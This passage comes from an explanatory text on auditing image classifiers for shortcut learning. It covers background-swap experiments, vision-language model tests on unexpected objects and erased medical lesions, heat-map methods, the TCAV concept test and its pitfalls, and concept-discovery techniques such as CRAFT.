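Later work found that the answer depends heavily on the object's size. For *Corner Cases* (2025), Fatima, Jung and Keuper cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and used software to fill the holes. They then pasted the objects back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto either the original background or one from another class. ConvNeXt, a newer network that gets 85.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, had these accuracies:

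| Share of the picture the object fills | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |

When an object is in the centre, changing the background lowers accuracy by 12 points if the object fills a quarter of the picture and by 39 points if it fills a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner has much less effect. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, the main object fills about half of the frame on average and is usually near the middle, so the standard test rarely includes the conditions in which the background matters most. Someone auditing a gun detector for school cameras should test it on objects as small as those the cameras record.

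These gaps may be somewhat too large, because the researchers pasted the whole rectangle around each object, and its edges probably stand out more against a different background than against the original. They also made a harder version with backgrounds that strongly suggest another class, such as volleyball courts and canals with gondolas. On this version, ConvNeXt recognised 8.2% of the smallest objects in the centre and 1.0% of those in the corner.

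Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether the degree of mismatch between object and background matters. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each pairing by how closely the new object was related to the background's original object. All 35 models they tested were less accurate on distant pairings than on close ones, by about 9 to 19 points. CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions, also showed the effect, so exposure to language hadn't removed it.

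The researchers measured distance using the final layers of ten classifiers, and distances based on word meanings gave different curves. A background that seems strange to a person may therefore not be unusual for a model. Some backgrounds, mostly of human environments, made distant objects easier to recognise. An auditor would do better to use a range of backgrounds from the place where the model will run than to pick one that looks odd to her.

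Backgrounds alone also carry information. After the researchers removed the object and filled the hole, six representative models still identified the missing object in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Some of this accuracy may come from traces that the filling left behind.

### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models still miss objects in unusual scenes, although they learn from far more varied pictures than older classifiers. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked 18 of these models about objects in unlikely places, such as a train in an office, and about missing objects that the scene suggests, such as a ball on a baseball field. GPT-5 found about 71% of the objects that were present. It found 84% of the large ones, compared with 94% on an older benchmark with less surprising questions, so small size doesn't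 explain all the misses. However, the researchers had used GPT-5, working from text alone, to decide which objects were unexpected, so the questions may be unusually hard for it. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did slightly better overall.

Yang and colleagues started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They narrowed these down to 124 in which a misleading cue seemed to be responsible, such as an umbrella that made the model think it was raining on a sunny day. They then generated new pictures with the same cues. OpenAI's o3 answered 50.0% of the questions about these pictures correctly, compared with 85.5% of ordinary questions. Random guessing would have scored 40.7%. Because the researchers kept a question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, the result shows that strong models can fail this way but doesn't measure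 how often they do.

Both tests are from 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. The best recent evidence comes from medical images. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, took 219 images that contained a lesion, such as a polyp in the bowel, and used software to fill in the lesion with matching tissue. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They scored each model as follows:

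$$\text{ESG} = P(\text{“absent” or referred} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{“absent” or referred} \mid \text{control edit})$$

A perfect model would have an evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) of 1. A model that always gives the same answer, or that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit, scores 0. Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, and they still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. On a separate set of images, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra made the same error on 32% to 42%.

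None of the nine models reported a lesion on a blank picture, so the question alone didn't produce the answer. The models were presumably responding to something left in the erased images, perhaps surroundings that usually accompany a lesion, or part of the lesion that the software had failed to remove. Incomplete erasure can't be the whole explanation, because the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on 20 erased images that specialists had accepted. The test shows that the answers often don't depend on the visible lesion, but it doesn't identify what they depend on instead.

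### How heat maps are made

With edited pictures, the auditor has to choose what to change. Heat-map methods avoid this choice by giving every part of the picture a score. One family of methods uses gradients. For each pixel, software calculates how fast the score for "cow" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

$$G_i = \left|\frac{\partial s_{\text{cow}}}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The pixels with the largest values appear brightest on the map. Grad-CAM, a widely used variant, uses the gradients at a late layer. Each number there covers a larger area of the image, so the maps show blurry regions instead of scattered dots. Gradient methods require access to the model's weights.

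Other methods hide one region at a time, for example with a grey square, and record how far the score falls. An outsider can do this if the model returns scores. But the grey square adds a new object to the picture. In examples that Kang, Anzaku and colleagues chose for *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), blacking out parts of the picture made ResNet-50 mistake a panda for a soccer ball and a corgi for a doormat. A drop in the score may therefore come from the covering as well as from the loss of what was underneath.

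A vision transformer offers a way around this. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network processes together with the others. The network can work with any number of tokens, so software can leave one out without putting anything in its place. Kang's team used networks that divide a picture into 196 patches. They recorded the network's confidence in the correct label for the full picture, ŷ, and its confidence without patch *k*:

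$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

They then compared patches inside and outside the box that annotators had drawn around the object, dividing the largest drop in confidence outside the box by the largest drop inside it. If removing a background patch lowers the confidence by up to 0.20, and removing a patch of the object lowers it by up to 0.08, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

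Among correctly classified ImageNet pictures, the average ratio ranged from 0.35 to 0.68 across three networks with the same design but different training. Ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and space bars had some of the highest ratios. Some balls fill only one patch, and some of the annotators' boxes are wrong, so a high ratio is a reason to look at a picture but doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut. The method also picked out watermarks that had influenced predictions.

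Kang and colleagues also trained three networks to classify breast masses on mammograms. In some of their example images, the most influential patches lay outside the breast, in what they describe as chest fat. They don't report how often this happened, so the examples illustrate the method but don't measure how reliable the networks are. The ratio also treats the whole breast as relevant, so a network that relied on the wrong feature inside the breast would pass.

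The researchers compared their maps with Grad-CAM's by removing the 20 patches that each method ranked highest. In the conventionally trained network, confidence fell by 0.20 with their method and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM. This comparison favours their method because it ranks patches by how much confidence falls when they are removed.

Gradients and single removals can both miss a cue that appears twice. Suppose a horse photograph contains two copies of a tag, and either is enough to give the maximum score:

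$$s = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are 1 when the first and second tags are fully visible and 0 when they are missing. When both tags are present, the score stays at 1 whether one tag is faded slightly or removed entirely. Both kinds of map would therefore leave the tags unmarked, although removing both would lower the score to 0. Hospital X-rays may well have this problem, since Zech's team found that most regions of a picture were each enough to identify the hospital.

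### What heat maps leave out

A heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which of their properties mattered. Fatima and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a picture of a stick insect that ResNet-50 had labelled as a whiptail, a kind of lizard. The network seemed to be using the insect's surroundings. To understand why, they had to look through other pictures of whiptails, most of which had similar outdoor settings. Even then, they couldn't tell from the maps whether the network had responded to the colour of the ground, its texture or something else.

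The problem is worse when the map marks the object itself, because the result looks reassuring. A bright patch on a cow's head could mean that the network recognises the shape of the head, or that it has learned to detect a yellow ear tag.

Each map also explains only one prediction. If a shortcut affects 5% of pictures, an auditor who looks at ten randomly chosen maps has about a 60% chance of seeing no sign of it. She would need about 59 maps to bring that chance below 5%. She would still have to recognise the shortcut, which Lapuschkin's team at first failed to do with the aeroplane padding.

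Some maps may depend little on the network. Kang and colleagues recount that in 2018 a team led by Julius Adebayo showed that certain methods produce plausible maps even for networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a map that looks the same before and after training can't be evidence of what the network learned. For example, a method that mostly traces edges will outline a cow whatever the network does. An auditor with access to a model's weights can repeat this check by randomising them and drawing the maps again. If the maps barely change, she should use another method.

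Heat maps have nevertheless worked well for finding shortcuts that occupy one small area and look out of place. They led researchers to the copyright tag on the horse pictures and drew attention to the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. In such cases, anyone can see what is at the marked spot, and the auditor can edit it out to check whether the classifier relies on it. Heat maps are much less help with properties that affect the whole picture, such as sharpness or scanner settings, because there is no one spot to mark. Only user studies can show whether people notice a shortcut on a map when nobody has told them to expect one.

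### When to go on to concepts

Sometimes these steps are enough, and a concept test would add little. Suppose a heat map highlights a tag, and the score falls when the auditor removes the tag and rises when she adds it to other pictures. She has then found a shortcut and can describe it to the developer.

A concept test is worthwhile when an investigator can name the property she suspects but can't change it alone. She may suspect that a network recognises zebras by their stripes, for instance, but painting out the stripes also changes the animal's brightness and outline. A concept test is also worthwhile when a heat map marks the right object but several of its properties could be responsible. If accuracy is poor in one group and no edit explains it, she may not have thought of the right property yet, and concept discovery can suggest candidates.

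Examining a network's activations can also reveal that it detected the right object but didn't use the evidence. Bersch and colleagues decoded which class each image patch pointed to in one vision transformer. In some of its wrong predictions, many patches had pointed to the correct object. Giving those patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures the researchers had analysed. Neither the final score nor an ordinary heat map would have shown this evidence. An auditor who can only submit pictures will need to ask the vendor for access to the activations.

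## Testing for a concept you can name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known test for a named concept, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An auditor collects photographs that show the concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to it, and measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a label. The result is a single number, which is unreliable if the photographs represent the concept poorly.

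### From concept pictures to a score

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras. TCAV has six steps:

1. She collects photographs of striped things, such as shirts and awnings, and a second set of random photographs.
2. She picks one layer of the network and records its activations for every photograph in both sets.
3. Software fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and answers "striped" if the sum exceeds a threshold.
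4. The list of weights is a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two sets (its normal), pointing towards the striped side. Scaled to length 1, this is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
5. For each of many zebra photographs, software calculates how fast the "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
6. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive.

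Step 5 uses a directional derivative. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on picture $x$, $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the CAV of concept $C$. The picture's sensitivity to the concept is then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon\, v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

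If $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$, the TCAV score is

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

The network doesn't need a label for stripes or any retraining, and the concept set can be small. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures of each concept from a search engine and found that arms mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" score than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which a picture generated to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

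### A worked example

Real layers have thousands of activations, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For the first zebra photograph, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), meaning that the "zebra" score rises with the first and third activations and falls with the second. The sensitivity is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.24 - 0.16 = 0.08$$

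A small step along the CAV would raise the "zebra" score, so this photograph counts toward the TCAV score. A second photograph, with gradient (0.1, −0.3, 0.2), has a sensitivity of 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, so it doesn't count. If 164 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 164/200, or 0.82.

This means that a little more of the concept would raise the network's zebra score in 82% of the photographs. It doesn't mean that stripes account for 82% of the network's decision, or that the network would fail to recognise 82% of zebras without them. A concept that is irrelevant to the class should get about 0.5, and a value near 0 suggests that the concept counts against the class.

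### The test against random concepts

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random, and a meaningless CAV can get a high score by luck. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a correction for testing multiple hypotheses. In one layer of a widely used network, a CAV for dots got a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important concept for zebras.

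Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, used a version of the test that needs less computation. They trained 30 CAVs for each concept and compared their scores with those of CAVs trained to separate one random set from another, requiring a p-value below 0.01. The random CAVs' scores usually average close to 0.5, but it is safer to measure that average than to assume it.

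Passing the test doesn't make a concept important. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference from 0.5 is highly significant, even though the concept raises the class score in barely more than half the photographs. The runs also usually use the same concept photographs. If most of the striped things in them are clothes, every run can pick up on clothing instead of stripes, and the scores will still agree with each other.

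The test is also no use in a layer with no non-linear step after it. The gradient there is the same for every picture, so a single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

### What counting signs loses

TCAV uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose 164 zebra photographs have a sensitivity of 0.001 and the other 36 have a sensitivity of −0.5. The TCAV score is 0.82, although the average sensitivity is about −0.09. TCAV also treats a sensitivity of zero the same as a negative one, so it can't distinguish a class score that has levelled off, like the horse score in the earlier example with two copies of a tag, from one that the concept lowers.

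Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an auditor can get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next just from drawing different random photographs. They proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on pictures, text and tables. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, because some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. They recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

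Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. For *m* pictures, their score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of picture *i*, and $\tau_i$ is its standard deviation across CAVs fitted to different samples of photographs. The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant κ sets how sharply it rises. If κ is 1 and $\tau_i$ is 0.16 for both photographs in the worked example, they contribute 0.69 and 0.13 instead of 1 and 0. Under the paper's assumptions, these are the probabilities that the concept really raises the score for each picture.

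Schnoor and colleagues advise fitting one CAV to all the photographs instead of splitting them among many runs. Their advice applies to the graded score, while Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging many runs for the original score. Averaging steadies the original score because that score jumps at zero, and the graded score has no such jump. With a suitable κ, the graded score has the same average as the many-run score and, under a model with normally distributed noise, no more variance. An auditor who uses standard software should probably still average several runs and report the spread.

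### Captions with a known answer

To check whether TCAV gives the right answer, Kim and colleagues needed networks whose behavior they already knew. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the data the caption always named the object, and in others they replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on the captions should do badly.

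All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, networks trained with a larger share of wrong captions tended to have higher accuracy on pictures without captions and a higher TCAV score for the picture.

This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. It compared only two concepts, and the reported results cover only two classes. The researchers made their concept pictures for captions by shuffling all the other pixels, so hardly anything else in those pictures could be mistaken for the concept. Nobody can isolate stripes or a skin disease so cleanly. The known answer was also approximate, because a network that uses captions when they are present, but can recognise the object without them, would look as if it had not used them.

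The researchers also tested whether people could get the same answer from heat maps. They recruited 50 people online and used two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. In each task, a participant saw four pictures with their heat maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. No participants saw TCAV scores, so the study didn't test whether people do better with those.

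### A network for eye disease

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels or scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an irrelevant sign.

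For level 1, the network departed from the doctors' rules. A kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 got a fairly high score. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for level 1.

Her response shows how a concept test can help an expert, because a named sign is easier to disagree with than a list of activations. But the result doesn't explain the grading error, since a sign that raises the level 1 score should, if anything, make the network choose level 1 more often. To find out whether the aneurysms caused the error, the researchers would also have needed to measure their effect on the level 2 score for the same eyes, or to edit the aneurysms out of the photographs.

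### Probes that track the company a concept keeps

The linear classifier in step 3 is also called a probe, and auditors often judge a CAV by the probe's accuracy on new pictures. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that this accuracy can be badly misleading. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet-50's activations, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without.

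They then tried to train probes on pictures that didn't contain the object. For horses, they collected pictures that the first probe had wrongly labelled "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary pictures without horses, and tested it on pictures of real horses. Across the 148 concepts, the second kind of probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the standard probes. The two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. By comparison, the CAVs for sinks and toilets, which are different but related objects, had a similarity of 0.44.

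Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that standard probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept, such as pasture around a horse. This experiment alone doesn't quite prove this. The researchers chose the second probe's pictures because the first probe had responded to them, so the two probes would be somewhat alike in any case. Some of the false alarms may also have shown animals that share real features with horses.

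In their second, more direct test, they kept the objects but replaced the backgrounds with random pictures. The accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They didn't report a control with the usual kind of background, so cutting and pasting may have caused some of the drop, as it did in the earlier tests of whole classifiers. But the drop is so large that backgrounds probably explain much of it. Visualisations also showed that the car probe responded to roads, and that the building probe often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

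A probe can therefore have the same fault as the classifier it is supposed to explain. Suppose an auditor tests whether a network recognises saddles by the horses under them, but her CAV for horses mostly represents grass. A high TCAV score would lead the developer to investigate the network's reliance on horses when it may be responding to grass.

These CAVs do carry some information about their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the CAV for dogs against all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes. That difference would be unlikely if the CAV represented only lawns and sofas.

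### Two picture collections, two directions

The choice of concept pictures can change a CAV almost completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained CAVs for 32 concepts in a network that recognises scenes, once with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with pictures from Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for rocks it was slightly below zero.

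The researchers suspect that the collections differ too much in what they contain. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. They recommend concept pictures that resemble the ones the network was trained on, and concepts that are easy for a network to learn. They also found that a related method explained "bathroom" in terms of toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom, so a network is unlikely to have recognised the room by first recognising those objects.

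Even clean concept pictures can give a misleading score if two concepts occur together in the network's training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red, although triangles also came in other colours. The TCAV score for red was then high for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. The network had correctly labelled all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had become similar, and an auditor could easily have mistaken the high score for evidence of a shortcut.

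### Different answers from different layers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and results from different layers can conflict. In the artificial pictures, Nicolson and colleagues found that crosses raised the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lowered it in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards in a late layer but had no clear effect in earlier ones. The probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, so their accuracy didn't show which layer's result to trust.

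In 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial pictures, and 14% of those in ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues also proved that a direction in one layer can match the effect of a direction in a later layer, for every picture, only if the calculation between the two layers has an unusual mathematical form. Standard non-linear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, don't have this form. So CAVs for stripes in two different layers don't represent quite the same concept.

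### Rulers and irregular moles

Nicolson and colleagues then trained a network to detect melanoma and tested it for several suspected shortcuts. One was the ruler, the subject of the popular but poorly sourced story about skin-cancer networks. The probes for rulers were accurate, but the TCAV scores indicated effects in opposite directions in two layers whose probes differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy. The researchers couldn't tell whether rulers affected the network's predictions. They found weak evidence of an effect from the dark corners that some cameras leave in the picture.

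The probes for medical concepts, such as irregular blood vessels, were poor, even though irregular features raised the melanoma score in most layers, much as a dermatologist would hope. The probes were 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the comparison set was pictures in which experts had marked the feature absent.

The new comparison set also made the CAV for regular blood vessels more similar to the CAV for irregular ones than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Both had been trained against the same pictures without visible vessels, so they may have represented little more than the presence of vessels. Nicolson and colleagues decided that the scores for the medical concepts were meaningless. Because the scores agreed with medical knowledge, an auditor who looked only at them would have had no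 reason to doubt them.

### Checking the CAV

An auditor can check what a CAV responds to before trusting its TCAV score. The simplest way is to sort other pictures by their similarity to the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for chief executives, pinstripes came first, presumably because the executives in the concept pictures wore suits. The auditor can also compare CAVs with each other, since opposite concepts shouldn't have similar CAVs.

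A localisation map marks the parts of a picture that lead the probe to detect the concept. Such maps showed that the probes relied on the upper corners, which sorted pictures had not shown. If somebody has outlined the object in each picture, the auditor can also measure how much of the probe's positive evidence lies inside the outline. She can repeat the test with random backgrounds too, ideally with ordinary backgrounds as a control.

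Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also propose a robustness score, which measures how little a CAV's output changes when pictures are flipped, turned grey or given new backgrounds. Standard probes scored 0.94 out of 1 for new backgrounds, even though this change cut their accuracy almost to chance. A high score is weak evidence that a CAV is sound, because any direction tends to score well. Among thousands of activations, a random direction is nearly unrelated to any particular change.

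### Repairing it

Some of the error arises because a linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, *Navigating Neural Space*, 2022). Suppose a concept raises only the first of two activations, while changes in lighting make both rise and fall together. The classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its CAV is close to (0.7, −0.7) instead of (1, 0). If a picture's gradient is (0.2, 0.5), the concept would raise the class score by 0.2 per step, but the CAV gives a sensitivity of about −0.2, which has the wrong sign even though the classifier separates the pictures well.

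Pahde and colleagues instead subtract the average activations of pictures without the concept from the average activations of pictures with it:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

They tested this with concepts they had inserted, such as timestamps on skin pictures, so that they could measure the true direction by comparing each picture with and without the timestamp. The difference of averages was closer to the true direction in every layer, but the linear classifier was better at separating the pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend the difference of averages for stable CAVs, because it is much faster and at least as steady for the same amount of computing.

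It doesn't help if the concept pictures themselves are confounded, since the average horse picture contains a lot of grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared it with other repairs. "Pooled" means that the probe must treat a feature the same way wherever it appears in the picture:

| How the CAV was found | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Positive evidence inside the object |
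|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 80% | 54% | 14% |
| Linear classifier | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Trained on object outlines | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Trained on object outlines, pooled | 73% | 61% | 23% |
| Mix of classifier and outlines, pooled | 85% | 59% | 21% |

Pooling improved the standard probe on all three measures and takes almost no extra work. Training on outlines helped more with random backgrounds, but people must draw the outlines by hand, and the method suits only concepts that have a definite location in the image. Even the best probe was right only 61% of the time on random backgrounds, so none of these methods fully fixes the problem.

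The other remedy is to use more and better pictures. With more concept pictures, linear classifiers became more accurate and less dependent on backgrounds, while the difference of averages hardly improved. The researchers also suggest adding hard negatives, which are pictures that show what usually appears with the concept but not the concept itself. For horses, these would include empty pastures and stables. Kim and colleagues use a similar idea in their relative CAVs. To isolate stripes, they train the classifier on striped textures against dotted and meshed ones instead of random photographs, so that texture in general no longer separates the two sets.

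Position can also be a confound. Nicolson and colleagues found that their CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the concept pictures made the probe more accurate, but the CAV still responded unevenly across the picture. They also recommend testing several layers. If the layers still disagree after these repairs, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive rather than choose the layer with the most convincing score.

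## Finding concepts nobody thought to test

An auditor can run TCAV only on concepts she has already thought of. One of the PASCAL VOC networks used plain blue borders as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes, and few people would have thought to collect pictures of such borders to test it. Concept discovery software instead extracts recurring patterns from a network's heat maps or activations, and a person then looks at examples of each pattern and tries to name it. The patterns are only candidate explanations, because a network can represent something without using it to choose a label.

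### Clustering heat maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding with spectral relevance analysis, which sorts a class's heat maps into groups so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of every map. Their maps come from a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing each activation's share among the activations that fed into it:

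$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what activation *i* contributed to activation *j* in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the share of the score assigned to *j*. If $R_j$ is 6 and *j* received contributions of 2 and 1, the two contributors get 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the score, unlike the values in a gradient map.

The analysis then has four steps:

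1. Software computes a heat map for every picture of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It compares the maps with each other and groups similar ones (spectral clustering).
4. The clustering also produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues. A large jump between two neighbouring eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups, which a person then inspects.

For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, this produced four groups. In one, the maps marked a horse and rider, and in another they marked hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both marked the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The tag probably formed two groups because shrinking pictures of different shapes puts it in different places. The method therefore depends on where a cue appears, so it suits tags and borders but may never group a cue that can appear anywhere.

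For aeroplanes, the jumps in the eigenvalues were large enough to draw the researchers' attention to the class, and they then found the padding. A person still has to identify what a group has in common and decide whether it is acceptable, for example whether hurdles are a reasonable clue to a horse.

### Splitting activations into parts

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses this photograph to introduce a method that looks for both the concept behind a prediction and its location in the image.

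The method starts with the pictures the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to learn what the network treats as a shovel. Software cuts these pictures into smaller crops and records a layer's activations for each crop. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the space around them with a constant value, which could distort the activations. Many networks are trained on crops, so crops should distort the activations less.

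The software then looks for a small set of building blocks that can be added together to approximate every crop's activations. If the table *A* has a row for each crop and a column for each activation, it solves

$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

Each column of *W* is a concept's direction, and each row of *U* lists how much of each concept one crop contains. If one concept has the direction (1, 0, 1) and another has (0, 1, 1), a crop with activations (3, 1, 4) contains 3 units of the first and 1 of the second. The amounts can't be negative, so concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise. The method only works on layers whose activations are never negative.

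To find out which concepts matter, the software multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and calculates each concept's total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } m_i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

*Y* is the class score, and the numerator is its average variation when only concept *i*'s multiplier changes. If the score were $2m_1 + m_2$, the indices would be 0.8 and 0.2. The random multipliers often weaken several concepts at once, so the index can also detect the importance of two cues that can substitute for each other, which gradients and single removals can miss.

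Finally, the software makes a separate heat map for each concept by tracing it back to the pixels. For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts were ones the researchers called "dirt", which is common in shovel pictures, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. For the class "chain saw", the method found the engine and the blade, but also heads, jeans, vegetation and tree trunks.

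Fel and colleagues tested the importance ranking on more than 100,000 pictures by removing concepts from the activations, most important first. The class score fell faster when they followed the Sobol ranking than when they followed TCAV scores. This supports the ranking but not the concepts' names, which people choose by looking at crops. A crop of ski pants also contains legs and snow, so an auditor would have to edit each one separately to find out which matters.

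When a concept looks like a jumble of unrelated crops, the software can take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. In a test of whether this makes concepts more coherent, volunteers tried to pick out the one crop among five that came from a different concept. Laypeople succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the finer ones, compared with 20% for guessing. Machine-learning experts did somewhat better on both, but their improvement with the finer concepts was not statistically significant. An auditor should therefore expect some concepts that she can't name.

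### Principal components of one class

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for harmful spurious features, which they define as features that can trigger a class's label when the object itself is missing. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. For each class, they multiplied the last activations before the scores by the weights for that class, then looked for the main directions of variation among the class's training pictures. The class score splits exactly into contributions from these components:

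$$s_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

A subgroup of unusual pictures tends to produce its own component. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The hummingbird component that captured the feeder contributed between −1.0 and 2.2 to the scores of five random hummingbird pictures. It contributed between 2.9 and 5.9 in ten photographs of feeders or similar objects without a hummingbird, all of which the network labelled "hummingbird".

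To help people interpret a component, software started from a plain grey picture and changed it to increase the component's contribution. The researchers used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, because the pictures from an ordinary network would have been meaningless noise. If the picture showed a feeder and no bird, and the network confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the network was probably using that component to identify hummingbirds by their feeders.

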